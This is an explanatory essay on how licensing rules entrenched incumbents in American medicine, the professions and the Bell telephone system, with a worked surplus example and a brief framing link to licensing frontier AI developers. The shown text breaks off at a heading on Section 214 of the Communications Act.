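# How Licensing Protected Incumbents in Telephones, Broadcasting and the Professions, and What That Means for Licensing Frontier AI

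## What a licence does and how it can protect those who hold one

A licence is legal permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments license doctors, broadcasters, banks and airlines, usually citing safety, reliability or quality, and often with good reason. But a licence also keeps people out, which can let those who hold one charge more because they have fewer rivals. The same rule can have both effects, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. A law that stops untrained people from performing surgery may save lives and also raise surgeons' incomes well above what their training cost them.

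An incumbent is a firm or person already operating when a government makes or applies a rule. A licence rent is the income above the competitive level that a holder earns because the rule keeps others out. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that incumbents get from the rules rather than from better or cheaper service. It can result from regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to steer regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. It can also be accidental, as when an honest regulator writes a test that costs a start-up as much as it costs a large firm.

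The United States has three long-running cases: the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones for much of the twentieth century; radio and television; and the licensed occupations. Since 2023 people have had a similar argument about licensing the developers of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### Licence, certification and registration

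People use the word "licensing" loosely for three different rules, which the economist Milton Friedman distinguished in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Later writers have mostly kept his distinction. One of them, registration, requires people who do a certain kind of work to put their names on an official list, and the state turns away nobody who is willing to do so. In many places, for example, building contractors give the state a name, an address and a description of their services, and then start work. Friedman's example was the taxi driver, whose number in the cab lets a robbed passenger identify the driver afterwards. The term "registration" now also covers lists open to anyone who meets a published standard.

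Certification grants a title or mark to workers or products that pass a test, but people without it may still do the work, and products without it may still be sold. *A License for Protection* (Kleiner, 2006) lists car mechanics among more than 65 occupations that are generally certified but not licensed. An uncertified mechanic may repair any car whose owner agrees, but a physician who treats patients without a licence can be fined or jailed.

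Licensing, certification and registration differ in whether they reserve a job title, the work itself or both. In the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a licence reserves both, certification reserves only the title, and registration reserves only the work, limiting it to people on a register.

The name a law gives a credential is a poor guide to whether it is a licence. American states commonly use the term "certified nurse aide", but an aide needs the certificate to do the job in a federally regulated nursing home, so it is in effect a licence. States also treat the same trade differently. In testimony to Vermont legislators, Hoober (2026) noted that California has voluntary certification for massage therapists, while Vermont has had mandatory registration since April 2021.

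Certification can also turn into licensing over time. In 1962, anyone could work as an accountant in most states, and only the title "certified public accountant" required a test, but Friedman observed that many states were reserving more and more tasks for holders of the title. Occupations rarely move the other way. Officials at the national council of licensing agencies could not give Kleiner an example of a licensed occupation that had gone back to certification or registration.

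In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence and another 2.5% held a certification but no licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The licensed share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and 6.4% in computer and mathematical jobs, the only broad group in which certification alone was more common than a licence.

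### Why governments control entry

Governments usually justify licensing by pointing to one of three problems. The first is that buyers often cannot judge quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account, in which buyers who cannot tell good from bad will pay only an average price, so the better sellers leave. The second is that users of a shared resource may interfere with one another, as when two radio stations in the same town broadcast on the same frequency. The third is that one network may be cheaper than several, because a second set of telephone poles and wires down every street doubles their cost without doubling the number of customers.

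Each of these supports only a certain kind of rule. Buyers' ignorance is a reason for a test or a label, but not obviously for a limit on how many people may pass. In an analysis published by the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed with an earlier model by the economist Hayne Leland that poor information commonly damages such markets, but found that a minimum quality standard, such as a test, may or may not leave society better off. Interference justifies a limit on the number of licences, but doesn't determine who should get them. The cost of duplicate networks may justify a single supplier, whose prices or profits governments have traditionally controlled.

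### A worked example of a cap on entry

Suppose demand for some service follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. The buyer willing to pay most would pay almost $100, and each one after that about a dollar less. Each unit costs $40 to supply, including a normal return for the supplier.

With open entry, competition pushes the price down to $40 and buyers take 60 units. Their gain is the total difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, a triangle with area ½ × 60 × 60, or $1,800. Suppliers cover their costs and earn nothing extra, so the total surplus is also $1,800.

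If the government now issues licences for only 40 units, the price rises to $60. Buyers' surplus shrinks to ½ × 40 × 40, or $800, and licence holders earn $20 above cost on each of the 40 units, a licence rent of $800. The total is $1,600. The missing $200 is the surplus lost on the 20 units that are no longer sold, for which people would have paid between $40 and $60.

The example so far has unfairly assumed that licensing does no good. Suppose instead that it improves the service enough to raise every buyer's valuation by $10. Demand becomes P = 110 − Q, and the 40 units sell at $70. The total surplus rises to $2,000, which is $200 more than under open entry. Holders collect $1,200 of that, and buyers' surplus is still $800, against $1,800 under open entry. Because the cap fixes the quantity, the price rises by a dollar for every dollar of added value, and the whole improvement goes to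 the holders however large it is. Society breaks even when the gain is $5 per unit, since 40 × $5 makes up the lost $200, but buyers as a group never break even because their surplus stays at $800.

Either of two changes to the rule would alter this result. The government could let anyone who meets the standard sell. If meeting it adds nothing to cost, the price stays at $40, buyers take 70 units, and their surplus is $2,450. If meeting it added $10 to the cost of each unit, the gain would vanish. Alternatively, the government could certify 40 units and let uncertified sellers keep selling. Buyers will pay at most $10 extra for a certificate worth $10, so certified sellers could charge no more than $50.

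| Rule | Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' rent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | $40 | 60 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |
| Licences for 40 units, no gain in quality | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Licences for 40 units, quality worth $10 more | $70 | 40 | $800 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| 40 certified units worth $10 more, others free to sell | $50 certified, $40 other | 60 | $1,800 | $400 | $2,200 |
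| Licence for all who meet the standard, at no extra cost | $40 | 70 | $2,450 | $0 | $2,450 |

The certification row gives figures for an argument Friedman made. If a certified trade admits too few people, the gap between its prices and those of uncertified practitioners widens and customers switch to the uncertified ones, so the trade has little room to exploit its position. Friedman concluded that certification satisfies almost every argument for licensing made by people outside the trade.

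That conclusion depends on the harm falling on the buyer. The table counts only buyers and sellers, and Friedman conceded that an incompetent physician might start an epidemic. Suppose that in the first case, with no gain to buyers, each unit sold under open entry does $5 of damage to strangers, which licensing prevents. Open entry is now worth $1,800 less $300, or $1,500, and the capped licence is worth $1,600. Society is $100 better off with the capped licence, although customers lose $1,000 and licence holders gain $800. Certification would do little here, since a buyer has no particular reason to pay for a stranger's safety. A licence open to everyone who meets the standard would do better than the capped one, as long as meeting the standard is cheap, so the safety argument supports the test but the cap needs a separate justification.

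### Questions to ask of a licensing regime

The demand curve in a licensed market is rarely known, but anyone can read the licensing rules. Small differences in those rules matter because new firms are fragile. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) reports that more than 60% of the firms entering a manufacturing industry typically leave it within five years, and that new firms fail far more often than established companies expanding into the industry. A year's delay that an established company can absorb may put a start-up out of business.

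Seven questions cover most of what matters about a licence. The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 limits when member states may require service businesses to get prior permission, and its section on *Authorisations* sets rules on several of these questions.

1. What does the government license: the firm, the product or the checker? A licence for the firm stops a newcomer before it has sold anything. A licence for the product, as with medicines, lets any firm try and holds back only the item that fails. Where the government licenses the checkers, a protected position can form among them too.

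2. Who sets the test, and who applies it? Friedman quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that 75% of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of practitioners of the trade. Such boards have at least a motive to be strict when work is short. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* describes research by Elton Rayack in which failure rates on ten of twelve licensing exams were higher when unemployment was higher. Accountants' exams showed a similar pattern until reforms brought in nationwide grading. Another remedy, which Kleiner takes from the researcher Benjamin Shimberg, is a board with a majority of public members.

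3. Who must prove harm or safety? An applicant who must prove safety waits, and bears the cost of doubt. If the regulator must prove harm, the public bears that cost. The directive allows prior permission only where no milder measure would work, in particular because inspection after the fact would come too late.

4. Are the criteria published, and can an outsider measure whether an applicant meets them? Under the directive they must be clear, objective and public in advance. A vague standard such as "good character" leaves room for whatever the board happens to dislike.

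5. Is there a cap on numbers? It may be explicit, like Hungary's rule tying new pharmacies to a threshold of about 5,000 inhabitants, which the OECD cites. It can also be hidden in a limit on training places.

6. How do incumbents get in, and how do they renew? Grandfathering lets existing operators in without meeting the standard set for newcomers. It spares them the cost of changes they could not have foreseen, but it can defeat the rule's own purpose. The OECD cites research on American air-pollution law in which exemptions for existing chemical plants kept older, dirtier plants in business and slowed the improvement in air quality. At renewal the matching advantage is renewal expectancy, the edge that a sitting holder has over a challenger. Most large European airports had a strong version of it: an airline that used its landing slots one year kept them the next.

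7. Can a rejected applicant appeal, and does the licence expire? The directive requires a reasoned refusal that the applicant can challenge in court. It also requires a deadline fixed in advance, and if the authority misses it the applicant normally has permission. On expiry it distinguishes two situations. Where anyone who qualifies can hold a licence, the licence should generally not run out. Where natural resources or technical capacity limit the number, it must run out, with no automatic renewal and no advantage for the last holder.

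Several of these questions arise together in the regulation of credit-rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category of agency whose ratings would count under federal rules. In effect, the SEC was licensing checkers, at least for regulatory purposes. Others could still publish opinions, but those opinions did not carry the same legal weight. According to the OECD, the three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, were grandfathered into the category.

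For everyone else, the test was whether the main users of ratings already recognised the agency nationally as credible, according to the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007). Staff decided case by case, by letter, and critics complained that the process was opaque. The test was also nearly circular, because an agency without the designation had trouble winning the recognition it needed to qualify. A 2006 act of Congress replaced the letters with a registration programme.

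More agencies registered, but the market moved little. The same three agencies still received 91% of revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Part of that share has causes other than entrenchment. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, pointed out that an agency needs years to build a reputation, and that private contracts and investment guidelines often name particular agencies. A firm can earn a reputation, but the contracts are harder to classify, because some parties may have chosen those agencies when the SEC's list was short.

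## How medicine and other professions became licensed, 1870s to 1930s

At the end of the Civil War, almost anyone in the United States could set up as a physician. Several colonies and early states had licensed doctors, but legislatures repealed most of those laws between 1830 and 1850. Hamowy (1979), in *The Early Development of Medical Licensing Laws in the United States, 1875-1900*, attributes much of the repeal to the eclectics and homeopaths, two schools of medicine that competed with regular physicians. Regular physicians bled and blistered their patients and dosed them with mercury and antimony, which killed many of them. Eclectics used plant remedies, steam baths and rest. Homeopaths gave extremely diluted drugs and recommended fresh air and a proper diet, so their patients avoided the mercury. By 1860 the country had about 55,000 physicians, or 175 per 100,000 people, probably the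 highest ratio in the world.

Regular physicians wanted their competitors to be better trained and fewer in number. In 1847 they founded the American Medical Association (AMA), and in 1867 it urged its members to press every state to create a board that would examine all new doctors. The board's members were to come from the state medical society, and none could teach at a medical college. Most colleges were businesses that competed for students. Some physicians openly acknowledged the financial motive, including Stanford Chaillé, a professor at the University of Louisiana, who wrote that stricter requirements would bring "fewer doctors and larger profits for the diminished number".

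Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, recorded when each of the 48 states first licensed various occupations. Only five states had a medical licensing law before 1870, but every state did by 1900.

| Occupation | By 1880 | 1881–1900 | 1901–20 | 1921–40 | Later, or date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dentists | 6 | 31 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Pharmacists | 7 | 34 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
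| Accountants | 0 | 3 | 43 | 2 | 0 |
| Registered nurses | 0 | 0 | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Barbers | 0 | 2 | 12 | 27 | 5 |
| Beauticians | 0 | 0 | 1 | 41 | 3 |

The count overstates how much licensing there was. Many accountancy laws reserved only a title, which makes them certification rather than licensing, and many early medical laws were registration laws that hardly anyone enforced. Ohio's 1868 law required a diploma, but prosecutors could not prove in court that a defendant lacked one.

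### Who sat on the boards, and whom they let in

Alabama went furthest in giving the medical profession control over licensing. Under its medical practice act of 1877, county medical societies examined candidates, and a committee of the state society served as the state board of examiners. Jerome Cochran, who had reorganised the state society, wrote that the society's main purpose was to govern the profession and that medical science came second.

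In most states regular physicians had to share control of licensing. The governor of Illinois appointed a board of seven that included homeopaths or eclectics as well as laymen, according to *The State Board of Health of Illinois* (1883). This annoyed regular physicians, whose code of ethics forbade them to consult with "irregular" colleagues. In *The Doctorate Address, Delivered at the 40th Annual Commencement Exercises of Rush Medical College*, the speaker complained that a new doctor could receive his licence from men he was not allowed to consult about his first patient. From 1878, California let homeopaths and eclectics appoint their own boards. Texas barred its examiners from asking about treatment, because the schools of medicine disagreed about it.

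*Licensing American Physicians* (Sandvick, 2014) describes how regular physicians first promoted licensing to push homeopaths and eclectics aside, and later joined the educated and organised members of both groups in lobbying for it. Healers without an organisation lost out. An earlier thesis, *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915*, found that boards of regulars and irregulars worked together to prosecute other practitioners, including midwives.

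Under the Illinois law of 1877, a doctor could qualify by showing a diploma from an approved college, passing an examination, or proving ten years' practice in the state. The law required the examination to be "of an elementary and practical character", but few people took it. The *Report of the Proceedings of the Illinois State Board of Health* for October 1887 lists 99 new certificates in one quarter, excluding replacements. Graduates received 84 of them, long-serving practitioners without a degree received 14, and one person qualified by examination. Even so, the law changed who practised. The number of doctors without a degree fell from 3,800 when the law took effect to 575 at the start of 1890, and the total number of doctors in the state also fell.

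The ten-year rule was a common form of grandfathering, with versions in Ohio, Nebraska and West Virginia. It had some logic, since a doctor with a long record but no degree might well be competent, and a sudden ban would have ended many careers. But the exemption depended only on how long a doctor had practised, and Illinois and West Virginia counted only years worked in the state. A doctor who moved to Illinois after 20 years' practice in Indiana had to show a diploma or sit the examination, while a less competent doctor who had practised in Illinois for ten years did not.

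### *Dent v. West Virginia*

Dent, a doctor who had practised in Newburg, West Virginia, since 1876, brought the constitutional challenge. The state's 1882 law exempted only doctors who had practised there continuously for the ten years before March 1881, and he had practised for only about half that time. He had a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, but the board members for his district rejected it because the college was not "reputable" by the board's definition. Dent kept practising, and a court fined him $50. He argued that the state had taken away his profession, his only means of supporting his family, without due process of law.

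In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), Justice Stephen Field agreed that the right to continue in a profession is valuable and that a state may not take it away arbitrarily, but he upheld the conviction. Everyone may need a doctor, he reasoned, but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on a licence. A state may therefore set requirements, however strict, that are appropriate to the profession and that a person can meet by reasonable study.

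The ruling left boards considerable discretion. Field did not examine how the board had defined "reputable". He noted that Dent could have taken the examination after the board rejected his diploma, but did not. He thought an applicant whom a board treated unfairly could find a remedy in the state courts. He also wrote that a state could impose new conditions on practicing doctors as medical knowledge advanced. By that reasoning, the Constitution did not require the ten-year exemption that the legislature had chosen to grant. The historian James Mohr, in the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, counts the decision among the most significant events in American medical history.

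### How medical schools became the gate

The word "reputable", which decided Dent's case, soon mattered more than the examination. The Illinois board drew up minimum requirements for medical colleges in 1880 and began enforcing them in 1883. A college had to test applicants' general education and provide a course of average length, with practical instruction in a hospital. The board had no authority over colleges in other states, but it could refuse to recognise their diplomas. According to the minutes of its April 1883 meeting, published as *Illinois State Board of Health*, the board agreed to accept diplomas from colleges in Indianapolis and Joplin, Missouri, after both promised to meet its terms.

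In 1889 Florida became the first state to require doctors to have a diploma and also pass an examination. By 1915 all but three of the 51 state and territorial jurisdictions required both, and all but six let their boards reject diplomas from schools they considered inferior. In 1877 Illinois had let people without a degree qualify by examination instead, but by 1915 nearly every jurisdiction let only graduates take the examination.

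Whoever judged the medical schools now controlled entry to the profession, and the AMA had been grading them since 1906. Law and Kim cite figures showing that applicants were turned away mainly by the schools, which accepted about 60% of them between 1926 and 1941, while about 96% of those who took the licensing examination passed. They still regard licensing as the real constraint because schools chose their students with the licensing rules in mind. Milton Friedman later based much of his criticism of medical licensing on the AMA's control over the schools.

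### The Flexner Report and the Black medical schools

With free entry, the number of medical schools rose from 65 in 1860 to 100 in 1880 and 160 in 1900. In 1908 the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching asked the educator Abraham Flexner to assess every medical school in the United States and Canada, as *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine* recounts. In his 1910 report, Flexner called for a grounding in the basic sciences before clinical training and judged that many schools could not provide it.

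By the AMA's counts, the number of medical schools had already fallen to about 130 by 1910, when Flexner published his report, and it fell to about 95 by 1915. Flexner had no legal power to close a school, but licensing boards could ruin one by refusing to license its graduates, and his report gave them a reason to.

Seven medical schools for Black students were open in 1910. Flexner thought that only Howard, in Washington, and Meharry, in Nashville, should continue. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his judgment that the other five were "in no position to make any contribution of value". All five closed: Knoxville in 1910, Flint in New Orleans in 1911, Louisville in 1912, Leonard in North Carolina in 1918 (it had awarded no medical degrees since 1912) and West Tennessee in 1923.

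Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools*, estimated how many doctors the five closed schools would have trained by 2019 had they stayed open. They started each school at its historical average, between about three and eleven graduates a year, and added 0.9 graduates every year, the rate at which Howard and Meharry together grew after 1930, up to a maximum of 100 a year. This gave 27,773 additional graduates. Growth of 1.3 a year, as at the newer Morehouse School of Medicine, gave 35,315. With only Leonard and West Tennessee surviving, the estimates were 10,587 and 13,403 at the two growth rates.

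These figures show what sustained growth could have produced, not necessarily what would have happened. The five schools had about 800 graduates in total over their whole existence, and the calculation assumes that each would have found the money to grow to a size that took Howard and Meharry decades to reach. It also counts all graduates, not all of whom would have been Black. Campbell and colleagues estimate that there would have been 355 more Black graduates in 2019 alone, an increase of 29%.

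Flexner was not the only cause. The schools were short of money, and Campbell and colleagues report that Black enrolment began falling in 1906, after the association of medical colleges started requiring a four-year high school diploma. The requirement was the same for everyone, but segregated schooling made it much harder for Black applicants to meet. Even if every closed school had been of poor quality, the standard did not replace the places it removed, and patients whom white doctors would not treat had fewer doctors to turn to.

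### Why states licensed: ignorant patients or organised practitioners?

There are two main explanations for the spread of licensing. One is that medicine became harder to judge while Americans were moving to cities, where newcomers could learn little from a doctor's reputation among neighbours. The other is that practitioners wanted less competition and persuaded legislatures to limit it. Law and Kim point out that much of the usual evidence fits both. Under either explanation, practitioners would lobby for the law, entry would fall and incomes might rise. The explanations differ on quality, which should improve if licensing solved an information problem but need not if it only protected practitioners.

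Law and Kim first asked what led states to adopt licensing laws. For eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930, they related the chance of adoption to the share of people living in cities, a stand-in for anonymous dealings, and to the number of practitioners per thousand people, a stand-in for lobbying strength. More urban states licensed architects, lawyers, physicians and veterinarians sooner. States with more practitioners per thousand people licensed eight of the occupations sooner, including barbers, beauticians and plumbers. On this test, practitioners' interest explains more of the laws than customers' ignorance does, especially for barbers, since customers can judge a haircut themselves and a bad one does no lasting harm. Law and Kim read the results as more favourable to the explanation based on customers' ignorance, partly because states licensed dentists, physicians and veterinarians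 earlier than barbers.

Law and Kim then asked whether licensing slowed the growth of each occupation. In a simple comparison, it did so only for architects and veterinarians. But states with many practitioners were also more likely to license, which could hide an effect. To address this, they predicted whether a state licensed one occupation from how many of the others it licensed. This method also found slower growth for physicians and dentists, but no significant slowdown in the other seven occupations. It works only if a state's general tendency to license affected the number of dentists, for example, solely through its dental licensing law, which is hard to check.

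For physicians they had more detail, and scored each state by how many of seven requirements it had adopted. Longer schooling requirements reduced the number of doctors, but the first laws and boards did not. Requiring two years of college before medical school was associated with 0.28 fewer physicians per thousand people, about a sixth of the 1860 ratio, and requiring a four-year medical degree with 0.09 fewer. That fits the history of the boards, in which the schools came to matter more than the examination.

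Using data from 1929 to 1932, Law and Kim found no significant difference in doctors' incomes between stricter and laxer states. Friedman and Simon Kuznets had used the same data in 1945 to argue that licensing raised physicians' pay above dentists'. The newer result is weak evidence against them, because by 1929 the states differed on only three of the seven requirements. If the requirements that all states shared had raised doctors' incomes everywhere, a comparison between states would not show it.

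Each additional licensing requirement was associated with 7.8 fewer deaths per thousand infants, about one fewer maternal death per thousand births, and 1.8 fewer appendicitis deaths per 100,000 people. Cancer deaths, which even good doctors could do little about, did not change. The appendicitis result is the most persuasive, since the illness strikes more or less at random and surgery for it was improving. Stricter states also had more malpractice cases in their appeal courts, a result doctors had not lobbied for, perhaps because a licence gave courts a standard to hold doctors to.

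Law and Kim open with a story about a governor who asked the representatives of a trade whether they wanted a licensing law to protect the public or to limit competition. Their spokesman replied, "Governor, we're interested in a little of each." Law and Kim conclude that the evidence from this period fits the information explanation better, though they don't rule out the other.

### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

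Law and Kim's maternal mortality result rests on only two years of data, 1920 and 1930, and the effect looks suspiciously large. It implies that three more requirements for doctors would have nearly halved the death rate of about 6.5 mothers per thousand births, even though midwives delivered many of the babies. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) has a better test. In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, and in most states anyone could work as a midwife. A law that improved midwives should therefore have reduced deaths in childbirth.

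The campaign for these laws was partly self-interested. Doctors blamed midwives for puerperal fever, an infection that caused nearly half of all maternal deaths around 1900, and some wanted to go further than licensing and abolish midwifery altogether. Studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors were more likely to come straight from patients with infectious diseases, and they used forceps too often.

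Anderson and colleagues used annual figures from 1900 to 1940 to compare the change in maternal deaths in states that began licensing midwives with the change over the same years in states that did not. Deaths fell by 7% to 8% more in the licensing states, a difference of about 43 deaths per 100,000 births. One estimate is that midwives attended 40% of births in the years before the First World War. If so, deaths among their own patients would have fallen by about 18%.

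General improvements in hygiene do not seem to explain the fall in maternal deaths. Before these laws passed, maternal deaths were not falling faster in the states that adopted them than in other states. Nor did the laws coincide with fewer deaths from tetanus or from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene would also have reduced. In city records from 1900 to 1917, which include some cities that acted before their states, Anderson and colleagues found a similar fall of 6.7% after allowing for each city's own trend. Infant deaths fell too, but that result is less certain because many other campaigns were trying to reduce them.

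Most midwifery licences were not hard to get. Of the 18 states with figures from before and after their laws, eight required only basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and some states exempted midwives who had already practised for a set number of years. Even the least demanding laws were associated with about 5% fewer maternal deaths. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school seemed to help more, though the difference could be chance. Midwives were taught to keep clean, interfere as little as possible, and send for a doctor when something went wrong.

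There is no sign that these laws created a shortage of professional midwives. After licensing, the number of women who listed midwifery as their occupation in the census rose by 11.6 per 100,000 women aged 15 to 45, compared with an average of about 74, though this increase could be due to chance. But the census missed many of the women who delivered a neighbour's baby once or twice a year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped or who attended those births afterwards.

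## How the Bell System became a regulated monopoly, 1894 to 1934

When states began to license new telephone companies, around 1910, an applicant had to convince a state commission that the public needed another company. It could not qualify just by meeting a set standard, as most midwives could by learning the basics. The commissioners generally believed that one company was enough, and their decisions helped turn the Bell System, the group of companies headed by the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), into a monopoly. The monopoly lasted until long-distance rivals such as MCI and an antitrust case led to its break-up in 1984. According to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* (1985), AT&T had by many standards been the largest company on earth.

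### The independents, 1894 to 1907

Alexander Graham Bell's two basic patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894. Until then his company could sue anyone else who offered telephone service, and regularly did. It built mainly for big-city businesses, which wanted something better than the telegraph. In Quincy, Illinois, Bell's subscribers could call Springfield, 102 miles away, but not the other towns in their own county.

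In *Universal Service*, a history of the rivalry that followed, Mueller (1997) counts 1,074 independent commercial companies that started between 1894 and 1898 and were still running in 1902. Many began in small Midwestern towns and later moved into the cities. Farmers also strung their own lines, often with five to twenty houses sharing one wire.

| Year | Telephones of Bell and connected independents | Telephones of unconnected independents | Cities over 5,000 people with rival systems |
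|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 266,000 | 15,000 | 2% |
| 1897 | 415,000 | 100,000 | 23% |
| 1902 | 1,401,000 | 970,000 | 55% |
| 1907 | 3,958,000 | 2,280,000 | 57% |

By 1907 independent companies that had not connected to Bell had about 37% of the country's telephones. Mueller counts the connected independents on Bell's side, so the share owned by all independents was higher.

Competition brought prices down. The average monthly rate for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. In 1909 AT&T's own staff compared 27 cities with rival systems to 12 without, and found 11.2 telephones per 100 people in the cities with rivals and 8.2 in the others. Some of that gap may exist because independents chose cities where demand was already strong, but AT&T's comptroller attributed part of it to lower rates.

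The drawback was that neither side would connect its lines to the other's, so subscribers to one system could not call subscribers to the other. About 13% of users, mostly businesses, paid for both.

### How Bell fought back

Bell's managers cut prices temporarily, bought rivals, spread bad publicity about them, lobbied cities to keep them out and, eventually, built lines to the places Bell had neglected. Some local Bell companies charged $1 a month, or nothing, where an independent company had taken many of their customers. AT&T's president wrote in 1902 that such cuts had "rarely if ever succeeded". Buying rivals was expensive, and there were soon too many to buy.

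Bell also refused interconnection, the carrying of calls to and from another company's network. In 1894 an independent in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, offered to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange so that its customers could call Lexington. Bell's head office told its local companies to refuse such requests, and the courts agreed, holding that a common carrier, a company bound to serve all comers, owed that duty to the public and not to its competitors.

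The independents soon came to oppose connection too. When a company in Norwalk, Ohio, sued in 1896 to force a connection with Bell, the state's other independents persuaded it to drop the case because they were afraid it would win. They were building lines to small towns that Bell did not reach, and a victory would have opened those lines to Bell. Mueller argues that the mutual refusal made the network grow faster, since each side had to reach more places than the other. Between 1894 and 1907 Bell's local companies opened about 3,500 exchanges (the switching offices that connect a town's telephones) in places with fewer than 10,000 people. That was three times as many as they had opened in places of all sizes in the previous 17 years.

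*Preying for Monopoly* (Weiman and Levin, 1994) gives a harsher account of one Bell company, Southern Bell. When a rival appeared, Southern Bell priced below cost, which left the rival without the cash to expand even if it stayed in business. It built long-distance lines ahead of demand, isolating small-town independents and forcing them to merge on terms that suited Bell. In larger cities it influenced local regulation, first to weaken its rivals and finally to make its monopoly permanent.

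Mueller agrees that bankruptcy and Bell purchases eliminated many Southern independents after 1900, but blames cheap construction, unrealistically low rates and a lack of cooperation among the independents. The two explanations overlap, because a company whose rival sells below cost has little choice but to set its own rates too low. Price cuts that failed against a well-connected Ohio company could still have ruined an isolated one in Mississippi.

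Independents also needed a city franchise, in effect a local licence to run wires along the streets. In Washington, D.C., Bell's influence with Congress blocked a competitor in 1900. Indianapolis let one in, but the new company's franchise expired after 25 years and capped its rates at about half of Bell's, while Bell's franchise had no expiry date or price limit. City officials wanted cheap service, but low caps hurt many independents because their costs rose as they added subscribers.

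Gabel (1994), in *Competition in a Network Industry*, concludes that Bell's predatory tactics worked because government rules and the difficulty of raising capital prevented challengers from entering every market at once. New York fits this explanation. No rival exchange ever opened there, and independents up to about 80 miles away suffered because their customers could not call New York.

### Vail's case for one system

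Theodore Vail, who had managed the early Bell company, returned as president of AT&T in 1907 with the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". Mueller shows that Vail used "universal service" to mean that every subscriber should be able to call every other, not that every home should have a telephone, as the phrase now suggests. He argued that this required a single system, with state regulation in place of competition. Many business customers already agreed. In 1905 the Merchants Association of New York complained that two systems offered "either half service or a double price".

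Between 1909 and 1913, 28 states created commissions to regulate telephone companies or gave the job to an existing railroad commission. In Ohio, a company now needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity, in effect a licence, to enter another company's territory. The commission refused a company that applied in 1912 to serve the village of New Washington at lower rates, even though the village government supported the application. When another applicant pointed out that the existing company had let its equipment fall into disrepair, the commission replied that the remedy was to file a complaint. A judge held that preventing a "multiplicity of telephone systems" was the whole purpose of the Ohio act.

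One argument for keeping newcomers out was that Bell planned its lines for whole districts, including unprofitable areas. If anyone could build an exchange in the business quarter and demand a connection to Bell, newcomers would take the profitable customers and leave Bell with the rest. But this argument is mainly about the terms of interconnection, and the New Washington applicant was offering to serve a village, not a business quarter.

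Many states could also order rival systems to connect, but commissioners rarely used this power on competing exchanges in large cities. Bell's experience in La Crosse, Wisconsin, shows why it resisted such orders. The independent company there had 4,200 subscribers to Bell's 1,400. After the state ordered Bell to open its long-distance lines to the independent's customers, Bell's local subscribers gradually left and its exchange closed.

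In Los Angeles, where the two systems were almost equal in size, voters supported compulsory connection in 1915 by 63,194 to 14,921. The city's engineer had already advised against it, estimating that a switching centre to link the systems would cost $500,000 to $600,000 a year to run, about a third of the two companies' combined operating revenue. The city then used the expiry of Bell's franchise to make the companies merge.

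After the mergers, a medium-sized business in Buffalo that had been paying for two telephones probably saved money. Large users faced steep rate increases, and the new rates discouraged the shared lines that poorer households and small shops used. Bell could now raise prices that competition had held down.

### The Kingsbury Commitment and the Willis-Graham Act

By 1913 AT&T was buying rivals quickly enough to attract a federal antitrust suit, and the postmaster general wanted to nationalise long-distance lines. On 19 December AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised the attorney general in a letter that the company would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines. President Woodrow Wilson called the offer "very gratifying" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*,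 1913).

The promise about long-distance lines gave independents very little. It covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and about 95% of calls were shorter than that. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay the normal charge plus ten cents a call. Its customers could call Bell's subscribers but not receive calls from them. Mueller found no sizeable independent that accepted these terms.

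The ban on purchases mattered more, because it preserved competition in 1,234 communities for a time. But the Justice Department let Bell and the independents swap territories, so each became the only company in its own area. AT&T bought about 423,000 telephones between 1914 and 1920 and sold about 233,000, according to its own figures, which the website History of Computer Communications reproduces. Some of the companies it bought may not have competed with Bell, and the letter allowed those purchases.

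A centenary statement published by the FCC (Federal Communications Commission) calls the letter an important milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market. Mueller calls it a brief pause on the way to a monopoly that users, city councils and state officials also wanted. The Justice Department readily approved the swaps, which supports Mueller's view, although officials who feared a fight with Bell might have done the same.

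In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which allowed competing telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. Up to 1934 the commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions that came before it, according to History of Computer Communications. By AT&T's figures, it bought about 1.1 million telephones between 1921 and 1934 and sold about 150,000.

### Section 214 of the Communications Act

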